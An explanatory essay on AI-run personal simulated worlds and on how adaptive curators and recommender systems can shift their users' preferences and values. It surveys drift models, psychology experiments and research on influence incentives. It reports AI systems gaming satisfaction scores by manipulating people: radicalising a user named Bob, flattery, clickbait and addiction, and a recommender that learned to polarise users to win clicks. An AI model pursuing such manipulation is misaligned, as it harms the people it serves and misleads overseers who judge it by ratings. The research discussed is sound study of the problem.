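# How AI-run personal worlds could change their occupants' values

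## What is a personal world that adapts to its occupant?

A personal world is a simulated environment that an AI system makes for one person, called the occupant, and continually adjusts to that person's wishes. The AI system that runs the world and decides what the occupant encounters is called the curator. Nobody has built a personal world. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm, and is meant to address a problem that seems more political than technical. People want incompatible things, so an AI system powerful enough to serve everybody would have to decide whose wishes go unmet.

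But surroundings also shape people. Someone who spends years in a world that adapts to their wishes will probably come to want different things, partly because of what they encountered there. The curator then adjusts the world to fit the new wishes, and the occupant lives in the adjusted world. After enough rounds, it may be hard to tell how much of what the occupant wants is their own and how much comes from the curator.

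### The trouble with merging values

*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) divides aligning AI with human values into three tasks: finding out what each person values, combining the findings in a way that everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the combination. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, considers the second task the hardest.

A group may have no consistent ranking of its options even when each member does. Three neighbours who share a field could face this problem. Ann would most like a wood there, then a farm, then houses. Ben's order is farm, houses, wood, and Cara's is houses, wood, farm. If they vote on the options in pairs, the wood beats the farm, the farm beats the houses, and the houses beat the wood, each by two to one. Mathematicians call this Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century Frenchman who described it. In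 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of modest conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result.

Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings, so a system that could also measure how strongly each neighbour felt might avoid the problem, but it would still have to disappoint somebody. Yampolskiy cites work on both results, along with moral philosophers' long struggle to state our moral preferences coherently, and concludes that merging people's values without sacrificing someone's interests is probably impossible.

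In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an influential plan called "coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV. Under this plan, an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, wherever those extrapolated wishes agreed. Yampolskiy's proposal also uses extrapolated wishes, but doesn't require different people's wishes to agree.

### One universe each

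He proposes a separate world for every person, which he calls an Individual Simulated Universe. Ann gets her wood, Ben his farm and Cara her houses, and nobody can outvote anyone else. A superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, would act as the simulation itself, "optimally and dynamically adjusting" to the occupant's Personal CEV. A Personal CEV is what someone would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. The paper uses the term once and does not explain how to work out what a person's CEV is.

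These worlds need not be pleasant or fair. An occupant who wants danger gets it at a level matched to their skill, as in a well-designed video game, and one who wants to be a king, a slave or a villain can be. The occupant might keep a biological body, with robots looking after it, or live on as software. Software occupants would be easier to modify, back up and reset to earlier memories, while biological ones would probably keep a stronger continuity with the person who went in. Yampolskiy suggests copying one person at several points in life and giving each copy a separate world. He also thinks it would probably be desirable for some technical means to make occupants forget that they are in a simulation, to spare them the sense that nothing outside their own mind is real.

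The design allows for change after someone moves in. An "undo button" would reverse actions and experiences that the occupant regrets. Occupants could also "play" in other people's worlds, perhaps as a different character, and their own world would then adapt to any new values they discovered there. Two or more people could share a world by accepting a set of values that satisfies them all. A shared world would fit each of them less closely than a world of their own, so the paper adds a "divorce" option.

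Part of the merging problem remains, because simulations need machines and energy, which some system has to share out and protect. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that our galactic supercluster has the energy for trillions of such universes, so shortages may not matter for a while. But his open worries include the superintelligence that would act as an "operating system" for physical reality and occupants who might try to sabotage other people's worlds.

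Wishes about the shared world itself are harder for a personal world to satisfy. If Ann wants the actual field outside the village to become a wood, a simulated wood doesn't fulfil her wish, even if she can't tell the difference. The paper addresses this only indirectly, when it asks how living in a "fake" world would affect people's psychology and well-being.

A personal world may remind some readers of Robert Nozick's experience machine, a 1974 thought experiment about a device that gives its user a simulated life. Rodley's philosophy thesis *The Virtual Society* (2025) contrasts the machine with the virtual worlds that the philosopher David Chalmers defends. In Nozick's machine, events follow a script, and the user does not know they are inside, meets no other real people, and cannot leave before a time fixed in advance. In Chalmers's worlds, the user's choices decide what happens, and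 the user knows where they are, can bring friends, and can leave at will. The book in which Nozick described the machine also sketches a framework for utopia in which people move freely among communities, an idea that bears on whether occupants of a personal world can leave.

An Individual Simulated Universe shares some features with both Nozick's experience machine and Chalmers's virtual worlds. It responds to its occupant and allows visitors, as Chalmers's worlds do, but the occupant lives alone by default and may have forgotten that there is an outside. The responsiveness matters most for changes in values, because a curator can learn from the occupant what to show next, whereas Nozick's script is complete before the user enters the machine.

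### How near the technology is

Interactive world models, AI systems that generate a scene as the user moves through it, are the nearest thing to the scenery of a personal world. They have improved fast. Google's Genie 2, from late 2024, could not run in real time and lost details that were out of view after about ten seconds (TechTalks, *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3*, 2025). Genie 3 followed in 2025, and Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on October 27, 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes. It also generates sound and dialogue and lets the user change the scene by typing (Gangwar, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, 2026). For complicated requests, Google's language model Gemini monitors the scene as it forms, steers it step by step towards what the user asked for, and revises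 the steps when the user interrupts. This makes Gemini a rudimentary curator, although its target is a typed request and not the user's contentment. Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, expects more such pairings of language models and world models (Slashdot, *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds*, 2026). Paying subscribers to Google AI Ultra got access to Genie 4 on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can still drift. For example, a castle may gain an extra tower while the user is round the corner (Popular AI, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, 2026). Yampolskiy would call the technology ready when users can no longer work out whether their surroundings are synthetic, and Genie 4 is a long way from that.

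Social media has gone further in fitting the material to the person. Since October 2026, Facebook users have been able to direct their feeds with written prompts, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026). Meta, which owns Facebook, had by then also tried a feed of short AI-made videos called Vibes (Dorn, 2025, *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*). In January 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted apps with an AI that understands the user and can "even generate great personalized content for you" (Fortune, 2026). Such a feed would both make the material and fit it to one person. But people would still look at it for a while and put it down, so research on feeds applies to personal worlds only by analogy.

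### What a curator can measure

A recommender system is a program that chooses which items a particular user sees from a stock too large to browse, as when a music app picks the next song. Engagement is measured use of a system, such as clicks, watch time or return visits. Mehrotra (2026) reported in *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit* that Instagram's recommender systems had become better at predicting what people would watch next, and that Meta credited them with an increase in time spent scrolling, which is a form of engagement. A satisfaction signal is whatever a curator measures and tries to raise. It can be engagement, or the star rating a passenger gives a taxi driver.

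None of these is the same as what a person wants, which can mean either a preference or a value. A preference is a ranking of some things over others, such as tea over coffee at breakfast, which people show by choosing or state when asked. A value is a lasting commitment about what matters, and people can use it to judge their own preferences. For example, someone who believes they ought to keep fit but takes the lift to the third floor every morning has too strong a preference for the lift by their own standards.

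Lift rides are easy to count, but the person's commitment to fitness is harder to detect. It may show only in what they say on a thoughtful day, or in a gym membership they never use. A curator that learned from choices alone would give this occupant excellent lifts and could overlook their commitment to fitness.

### What the proposal takes for granted

Yampolskiy assumes that somebody will solve value extraction, the task of finding out what a person values. His candidate methods include brain scanning and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. He declines to judge how likely they are to work. The assumption also appears in the abstract of the journal version, retitled *Metaverse*.

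This is a fair simplification for a paper about merging values. In a world that adapts, though, the curator has to keep measuring the occupant's values for as long as they live there, and every measurement after the first is of a person who has been living in the curator's world. Even an instrument that measured the occupant's current values perfectly would not show how they came to hold them.

The paper also assumes a well-aligned AI that will not "directly hack the agent to game the feedback score", for example by stimulating the occupant's brain until they rated every day a ten. But a curator could also raise its score indirectly, by showing the occupant, over months, things that make a person easier to please. This requires no tampering with the brain, and friends, teachers and advertisers influence people in the same way. The paper does not say whether it would count as hacking. Yampolskiy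 also advises against evolutionary competition between the universes, which could set superintelligent systems against one another.

Finally, the proposal needs a sound measure of how well a world serves its occupant. The paper describes such metrics as "notoriously hard to design and easy to abuse". It suggests asking occupants for ratings while they are inside the simulation, again while they watch a recording of themselves from outside, and once more after they have tried other simulations. It also suggests peer review by other conscious agents. Every method except peer review relies on the occupant's own judgement, so if life in the world has lowered the occupant's standards, the lower standards will affect every answer. Peer review would add an outside judgement, but it would also bring back other people's values, which the occupant moved into a personal world to get away from.

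### Which changes should the world follow?

Suppose Ann moves in hoping to become a serious cellist. The curator supplies patient teachers, hard pieces and an occasional audience. Ann rates the concert evenings highest, so the curator arranges more of them, and it chooses easier pieces because the concerts go better with them. Four years later Ann loves applause, finds practice pointless and rates her life nine out of ten. This is preference drift, a gradual change in what a person wants caused by living with an adaptive system. The curator followed her wishes at every step. It isn't obvious that anything went wrong, because people outside simulations also give up ambitions and are glad they did.

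The paper's provisions do little to settle the matter. The undo button helps only if Ann regrets the change, and she doesn't. Visiting another cellist's world might revive her old ambition, if she chose to go, and her own world would then adapt to that ambition as it had adapted to her love of applause. Personal CEV looks more promising, since a better-informed Ann might see how four years of ratings had changed her and object. But the extrapolation has to start from some version of Ann, and starting from the newcomer could lead to a different person than starting from the contented performer. Choosing among her earlier, present and later wishes is itself a problem.

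The proposal gives no rule for which changes in an occupant's values the world should follow. The world cannot simply hold to the values the occupant had on arrival, because Yampolskiy wants it to adapt to the values that people bring home from their visits. It cannot follow every change either, because the curator could then do its job by making the occupant easy to satisfy. A rule would need an account of what makes a change acceptable, and the paper gives none. The omission is understandable, since Yampolskiy describes the paper as exploratory and its subject is merging different people's values. Still, once each person has a separate world, most of the remaining problem is knowing what one person wants over time, which the proposal does not address.

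Yampolskiy counts it as an advantage that when one of these AIs fails, the damage stays inside its own simulated universe. That may be true of accidents, but if all the curators share a design, a poor rule for following changes would operate in every universe at once.

It could then do two kinds of harm. Homogenization means that people's values become more alike, and entrenchment means that a person becomes less open to revising their own. Suppose three occupants enter their worlds at 2, 5 and 9 on a scale from 0, for someone who cares only for solitude, to 10, for someone who cares only for company. If they are at 5, 5 and 6 ten years later, their values have homogenized, even if each of them would willingly reconsider. If they are still at 2, 5 and 9 and no argument or experience could change their minds, they are entrenched but not homogenized. The scores alone can't show entrenchment,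 because an occupant who has considered a good objection and kept their view gets the same score as one who can no longer consider objections.

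## How can getting what one likes change what one likes?

Ann, the cellist who came to love applause, had a curator that only followed her ratings. Such a curator can change what she wants without having any plan for her. It is enough that she likes a thing somewhat more once she has had it and that the curator keeps supplying what she likes.

In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), Dean and Morgenstern reduce this loop to a single rule, which they adapted for recommender systems from earlier research on how opinions polarize.

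### A rule for drift

The model represents a person's taste as an arrow, p, and each item as another arrow, q. Every arrow has length one, so arrows differ only in direction, and each direction stands for some mix of attributes, such as a film's genre and mood. The person's liking for an item is the inner product p·q, which here equals the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 (indifference) when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

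Once the person has consumed the item, their taste becomes

p + η(p·q)q

rescaled to length one. The number η (the Greek letter eta) is positive and sets how impressionable the person is. An item the person likes pulls their taste towards it, and the pull is stronger the more they like it. An item they dislike pushes their taste away.

Suppose the curator serves the same item over and over. Split the taste arrow into a part that lies along q, with length cos θ, and a part at right angles to q, with length sin θ, where θ is the angle between taste and item. The update stretches the first part to (1 + η) cos θ and leaves the second part alone. Rescaling then changes both parts by the same factor, so their ratio stays as it was. That ratio is tan θ, which means that each exposure divides the tangent by 1 + η. After t exposures,

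tan θₜ = tan θ₀ / (1 + η)ᵗ

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, and so does the angle. Anyone who liked the item at all at first will therefore end up with a taste that points straight at it.

With η = 0.1, a faint liking of 0.1 rises to 0.74 after 25 exposures and to 0.996 after 50 in total. The tangent starts at 9.95. The first 25 exposures divide it by about 10.8, leaving 0.92, and all 50 divide it by about 117.

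| Exposures | Liking that starts at 0.1 | Liking that starts at 0.5 | Liking that starts at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 50 | 0.996 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

People may grow less impressionable with time, so Dean and Morgenstern also consider a case in which η falls at every step. Taste still converges, and in the simplest version the tangent after t exposures is its starting value divided by t + 1.

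Rescaling treats taste as a fixed budget, so one liking can grow only at the expense of others. For example, an occupant named Tom might have a taste with only two parts, liking long novels at 0.995 and quiz shows at 0.1. After fifty quiz shows, he likes novels at 0.08 and quiz shows at 0.996, although nobody has criticized novels to him. Without rescaling, he would like novels as much as ever, but his liking for quiz shows would grow by 10 percent with each showing, without limit. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, criticize another model of drift for predicting unbounded interest in one kind of content, which is implausible. A fixed budget is a reasonable assumption for interests that compete for the same free time, but a less reasonable one for interests that don't, such as Tom's tastes in films and soup.

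### Why high ratings say so little

Dean and Morgenstern judge a recommender by its total shortfall, which is the sum of the gaps between the best possible rating, 1, and the ratings the person gives. If the person liked an item at all at the start, the total shortfall from repeating it stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs. With η = 0.1, an item first rated 0.1 has a total shortfall of about 18, and one first rated 0.9 has a total shortfall of about 0.6. Over a thousand exposures, their average ratings are 0.98 and 0.999. An inspector who looked only at averages could hardly tell a curator that had matched Tom's existing tastes from one that had turned him into a quiz-show fan.

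The curator doesn't need to know much about Tom either, only whether he leans towards an item or away from it. Dean and Morgenstern describe a procedure that starts with two items, one the person likes and one they dislike, without knowing which is which. It serves one of them for a trial period, then permanently keeps it if the noisy ratings add up to at least zero, or switches to the other if they don't. The expected shortfall then grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the running time.

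A feed has to choose from what other people have made, which may not include an exact match for a given person's taste. A personal world could make items to order. If an item q exactly matches the person's taste p, the update produces (1 + η)p, which rescales to p, so taste never moves and every rating is a perfect 1. But if a feed repeatedly serves the nearest available item, taste moves to that item and stays there, although Dean and Morgenstern find a way to hold taste nearly still by mixing items at random.

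In the model, a curator that reads its occupant's taste perfectly causes no drift, but small errors can add up to a large change if they always lean the same way. Suppose the curator's estimate of Tom's taste is always five degrees too far toward quiz shows. By the same rule, with η = 0.1, each item turns his taste by a little under half a degree. After about 200 items, his taste has turned 90 degrees and he is indifferent to what he loved most at the start, even though he rated every item 0.996. Random errors would partly cancel out, so his taste would change much more slowly.

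### Choosing an outlook that pays

Real people also work on their own tastes, which the person in Dean and Morgenstern's model does not do. For example, someone who has to move to a cold country may decide to learn to enjoy winter. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) offers an economic theory of this, in which people adopt worldviews partly based on the experiences they expect to have. A worldview here is an outlook that shapes how people judge their experiences, which makes it closer to a value than to a preference.

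A person considering a new outlook can judge the life that would go with it by how good it seems now or by how good it will seem once they have changed. The theory gives the present outlook a weight λ (lambda) and the anticipated one a weight 1 − λ. The economists say that people with a low λ have a flexible mindset.

Some invented numbers show how surroundings can affect whether a person's outlook changes. Ann arrives with a craftsman's outlook, under which an evening of hard practice is worth 8 and an easy concert is worth 3. Under a performer's outlook, the concert would be worth 9 and the practice 2. If she keeps her outlook and practises, she scores 8. If she becomes a performer and gives concerts, she scores 9(1 − λ) + 3λ, or 9 − 6λ, where λ is the weight given to her original outlook. This is more than 8 only if λ is below one sixth, so Ann will stay a craftsman unless she is unusually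 flexible.

The curator might then thin out the good teachers because concerts get better ratings. Once practice is worth only 5 to Ann, switching outlooks, which is worth 9 − 6λ, is better for any λ below two thirds. If the world offers only concerts, keeping her old outlook gives her 3, so switching is better for any λ below 1. By the same logic, Bernheim and colleagues prove a general result in the theory's online appendix: when surroundings fix what a person will do, even a rather inflexible person drops the outlook that enjoys it less. Nobody has deceived Ann in any of these cases, and by her new outlook she is better off.

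Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built simulated users on this theory and tested different recommenders on them. A recommender that tried only to satisfy the users' current wishes still drove their preferences towards one spot. When users were shown random items, their preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. Carroll and colleagues note that engagement scores ignore changes in preference, so a system could overwrite what its users want and still appear to perform well. The result depends on the theory, however, and Curmei and colleagues object that Carroll and colleagues never discuss whether people choose their preferences in this way when they use a recommender.

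### Evidence that exposure and choice change liking

Both kinds of drift depend on facts about people, the simplest of which is the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In one of the experiments that Curmei and colleagues review, people looked at pictures of made-up but plausible products in various proportions. Each time they saw a proportion again, their rating of it rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain fell to 0.03 when the showing drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Unlike Dean and Morgenstern's rule, the mere-exposure effect can also improve a person's opinion of something they disliked at first.

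Choosing between things may also change how much one likes them. Psychologists have studied this since 1956 with the free-choice design, in which participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item's rating goes up and the rejected item's goes down. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having turned down something good, which people relieve by thinking less of what they rejected.

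Chen and Risen (2010) argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the design could produce this pattern even if nobody's tastes had changed. Because ratings are noisy, someone may give two records a 7 while slightly preferring the second, and will then probably choose the second and rate it higher next time. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated participants whose true preferences were fixed and still found the usual spread between chosen and rejected items. Alós-Ferrer and Shi replied in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof fails in general, but researchers had already begun looking for better designs in response to the criticism.

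One remedy is a blind choice, which existing tastes can't guide. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, participants rated holiday destinations before and after choosing blindly between them, and their ratings changed. But in *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression*, 44 people who chose blindly between landscape pictures showed no such change. The best summary is *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), which pooled 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), which is small to medium by the usual conventions.

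Some kinds of choice may not change preferences. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) used lotteries that paid real money, such as one with a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. They first paired these lotteries with plainly worse ones for some participants, who therefore chose them, and with plainly better ones for others, who therefore rejected them. Everyone then chose between the original lotteries and new ones that were neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Among the 586 people analysed, those who had earlier chosen the original lotteries picked them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them.

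This is consistent with the pooled result, since choosing a plainly better lottery means giving up nothing and should cause no dissonance. It suggests that choosing has little effect when people can see exactly what each option is worth. A personal world would mostly offer things that are harder to compare, such as two friendly villages or two ways to spend a birthday. But the landscape pictures were also hard to compare, so that difficulty alone doesn't guarantee the effect.

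Some of the changes last. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people rated holiday destinations higher after choosing them, both immediately and three years later, but only if they had made the choice themselves rather than followed a computer's instructions. This may be because people learn their own tastes partly by watching what they do. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* recounts an experiment in which people picked a favourite jam, the experimenters secretly switched it, and the tasters then justified a choice they had not made.

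Giving the occupant many choices may therefore not prevent their values from drifting. If the curator selects the options, each choice could make the occupant slightly more attached to something the curator selected. But it is unknown whether these effects would build up over thousands of choices.

### Boredom pulls the other way

Liking can fade with exposure as well as grow, and Curmei and colleagues collect several experiments in which it faded. On a 100-point scale, listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into it. Happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points over three viewings of 15 seconds each, and students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points in three days. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that boredom, which their model leaves out, works against the model's self-reinforcing loop.

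How much boredom protects a person depends on its form. Curmei and colleagues model one form as a steady return to a personal baseline, whatever the person has been watching. In some of their simulations, exposure moves taste a tenth of the way towards each item, while the baseline pulls it back a hundredth of the way. Repeatedly showing the same item would therefore hold taste ten elevenths of the way from the baseline to the item, so the baseline would have little effect. A stronger pull would matter much more, but nobody has compared the strength of the two effects in a deployed recommender.

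In another model by Curmei and colleagues, people respond to surprise, so their liking for an item grows as long as it is better than they expected. Once their expectations catch up, they are slightly disappointed, and their interest falls almost to nothing before something else catches their attention. Curmei and colleagues found no record of such cycles in the psychological literature on this kind of learning, and they treat the prediction as something to test.

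A curator could also prevent boredom by varying what it offers. Someone who is sick of one quiz show may enjoy another, so their taste for quiz shows can deepen even as they tire of each programme. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that offered only items in the direction the user's taste had just moved. It did worse than a standard method when tastes were fixed, but when tastes followed exposure it did better on both engagement and variety, because it kept the user's taste moving. Judged by these usual measures, the recommender would seem to solve the problem of boredom.

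### What the arrows leave out

Dean and Morgenstern's model leaves out learning. If Tom gives up quiz shows because he finds out that one of them cheated its contestants, the model can't represent a change made for that reason, since his arrow moves only when he watches something. The model also doesn't let him refuse an item, whereas a real viewer who noticed his tastes drifting might stop watching. The rule probably describes background music better than religion or politics, where people argue with what they hear.

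The model also leaves out other people. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) lists what others do and approve of among the influences on preference, along with a person's own abilities, since people tend to prefer activities they find easier. Both social influence and ability could strengthen or weaken drift in a personal world. A curator that trained Ann well might make her like hard pieces more. A curator that filled her village with simulated neighbours would decide what most people there seemed to admire. Although the model follows one person at a time, it does imply that two occupants who both faintly like an item will end up with the same taste if that item is all they get.

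Finally, Dean and Morgenstern's rule leaves out the values by which people judge their own preferences. Franklin and colleagues point out that people also care how their preferences change, and may accept a change that came from learning but object to the same change if it came from a technique they never noticed. Suppose Tom had once resolved to read more and watch less, while his sister had resolved to take herself less seriously and watch more television. Both now like quiz shows at 0.996. By their own standards, Tom has failed and his sister has succeeded, but their arrows and ratings are identical.

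## When does a system built to satisfy someone gain by changing them?

The curator that turned Tom away from the things he loved would have received slightly better ratings if it had left his taste alone. In other situations, a curator can score higher with a changed occupant than it could ever score with the original one. Its objective then contains an influence incentive, meaning that changing the person is part of the best way to score well.

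The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this worry about recommender systems in 2019, in a talk and in his book *Human Compatible*. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) summarizes his argument. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most total reward. A recommender rewarded for clicks may therefore learn to choose items partly for their effect on the user's later interests. If some interests produce more clicks than others, the best strategy could be to instil those interests first and then serve them.

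### Wishes that the system can alter

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the situations the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability of each next situation, and a reward function that scores every step. The reward function never changes, so the model cannot represent a person who comes to want something else. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the dynamic reward Markov decision process, in which the person's reward function can change.

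Their model adds a variable, θ (theta), for the person's state of mind, which covers whatever affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function, R(s, a, s′; θ). This is the score that a person in state θ would give to action a when it turns situation s into situation s′. The rule for what happens next covers the mind as well as the world:

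T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a, taken in situation s when the person is in state of mind θ, leads to situation s′ and state of mind θ′. The system's actions can therefore change the standard by which the person judges its later actions.

People also have opinions about moments they would live through in a different state of mind. Someone may be horrified today at the thought of being happily brainwashed tomorrow. The same event can therefore have several scores, and a designer has to decide which of them counts. The real-time objective scores each step by the wishes the person holds at that step:

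R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + … , with H terms in all

H, the optimization horizon, is how far ahead the system counts rewards when it chooses an action. The real-time objective is appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement already pursue something close to this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants when they click. A curator that asked its occupant for a rating every evening and tried to raise the total would also be pursuing something close to it.

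### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show a user named Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Converted Bob rates the same two actions at 100 and −100.

The first showing yields −100, because ordinary Bob judges it. Each later showing yields 100. Over H steps, the total is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2), while leaving Bob alone yields 10H.

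| Horizon (steps) | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9,800 |

The system gains by influencing Bob once its planning horizon exceeds two steps. This is true even though it has an exact model of what he wants in each state of mind and correctly adds up his honest scores.

One could argue that the total is also the right answer, because Bob spends most of his time getting what he then wants. That argument depends on treating 100 points from converted Bob as worth as much as 100 points from ordinary Bob, and philosophers and economists dispute whether anyone can compare satisfaction across a person's different selves. One could also argue that ordinary Bob should have given a lower score if he minded so much. With a horizon of ten steps, he would have to score the first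 showing below −800 to protect himself. But Carroll and colleagues point out that if ordinary Bob may adjust his scores to get his way, converted Bob may do the same, and each could keep adjusting in response to the other without end.

They also give an example in which the person prefers to be left alone whether or not they have been influenced. In the ordinary state, they rate being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. In the influenced state, they rate them 25 and 20. Yet over ten steps, leaving them alone earns the system 50 points, while influencing them nine times and then stopping earns it 185, because the influenced person rates everything 20 points higher. An occupant would fit this description if flattery made them rate everything more generously but they always preferred to go without it, so nobody could defend the flattery by saying that they came to want it.

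Influence isn't always bad, however. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for an example in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a woman named Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her couch. She hates the nudges while she is tired but is glad of them once she is energized. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but because the numbers are identical, the real-time objective favours influence in both cases.

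### Why enough time makes influence pay

The paper's Theorem 1 extends the arithmetic of Bob's case to a class of simple worlds. In these worlds, the person has two possible states of mind, nothing happens by chance, and the system can reach a situation where a particular action permanently moves the person from the first state to the second. The theorem compares the best long-run average the system can get without changing the person with an average it can get after changing them. Both averages are scored by the wishes the person holds at the time. If the second is higher by some fixed margin, then with a long enough horizon every policy that is best by the real-time objective will change the person.

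The proof works because the loss from changing someone happens once, while the gain recurs. The system needs only a limited number of steps to reach the right situation and take the action, so the loss is limited however badly the person scores those steps. Afterwards, the system gains at least the margin per step on average. If it loses 1,000 points and then gains 1 point per step, it breaks even after 1,000 further steps, and its total score stays higher from then on than if it had not influenced the person.

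The margin can be tiny, but it has to last. If people drift back to their old wishes, as some of the models of boredom in the previous section predict, the system has to keep renewing the change, and influence is worthwhile only when the gain exceeds the effort of renewal. Bob's case shows that this can happen, since the system does best by influencing him constantly even though he reverts whenever it stops.

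### Why a short horizon is not a full cure

One possible remedy, based on the theorem, is to make the system short-sighted, and this does remove some influence. During training, a system that looks five steps ahead can't carry out a manipulation that takes ten. It also has less time to make up for what it loses through a manipulation that does fit within its horizon, which is why Bob is safe from a system that looks only two steps ahead.

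But a system with a short horizon also misses the later losses that influence can cause. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement than honest news the first time but leaves the user disillusioned with the whole feed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user gives honest news 5 units of engagement and clickbait 8, while a disillusioned user gives honest news only 2 from then on. A system that looks one step ahead picks clickbait. Over ten steps, opening with clickbait and then serving honest news yields 8 + 9 × 2 = 26, while honest news throughout yields 50. A system that counts all ten steps therefore serves honest news until the last step, when it picks clickbait because there is no later engagement to lose.

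According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon could also make other strategies feasible, such as getting users addicted, which takes time but then keeps producing reward.

Sometimes influence is the best strategy only at intermediate horizons. In another of their examples, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 at every step. Changing the person takes two steps, each with a reward of -10, after which the reward is 9 and falls by 1 at each later step. By their calculation, influence is the best strategy only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create an incentive to change the person, but lengthening it to 20 would not. To choose the horizon well, a designer would need to know in advance how the person's satisfaction rises and falls after each kind of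 change.

It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, without planning a sequence, but it chose each one for the longest predicted watch time over the whole session. Such a system learns from records of what users went on to watch under the current recommender, and the company then deploys the new version, collects new records and retrains. Each round works as a step of reinforcement learning, and Carroll and colleagues prove that with accurate enough predictions the process reaches the same policy as planning over the whole session. They add that actual systems may fall well short of that policy, because predictions are imperfect and users and videos keep changing. By the same reasoning, a curator that picked each day's events by their predicted effect on this year's satisfaction would behave, after enough retraining,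 as if it were planning a year ahead.

### Do learning systems find the incentive?

A system that would gain by changing someone may never learn to do so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms that change the data they will later receive, for instance when a recommender changes its users' tastes or drives some users away. They call the incentive to cause such a change present if the change would improve performance, revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would tend to learn to cause it, and pursued if the learner actually does. An incentive that is present can stay hidden if the algorithm is short-sighted. A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive by chance or because it has too little data or capacity, so a system's good behaviour so far doesn't show that the incentive is hidden from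 it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built very simple test environments, where they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it.

Researchers found that the training set-up can reward a system for changing its users even when the system looks only one step ahead, a limit meant to prevent this. In population-based training, engineers run many learners side by side and copy the successful ones. Learners that happen to make their future users easier to serve get better scores later, so the copying spreads that tendency.

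Kasirzadeh and Evans tested a learner that plans ahead. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source, and earns a point for each click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 75 percent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on social media studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

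The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter, it mainly showed them right-wing articles, each of which lost it about 0.3 of a click with a strongly left-wing user. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly gave centrists what they already liked, because its recommendations could not change their preferences. It followed the same pattern with partisan users it had not been trained on.

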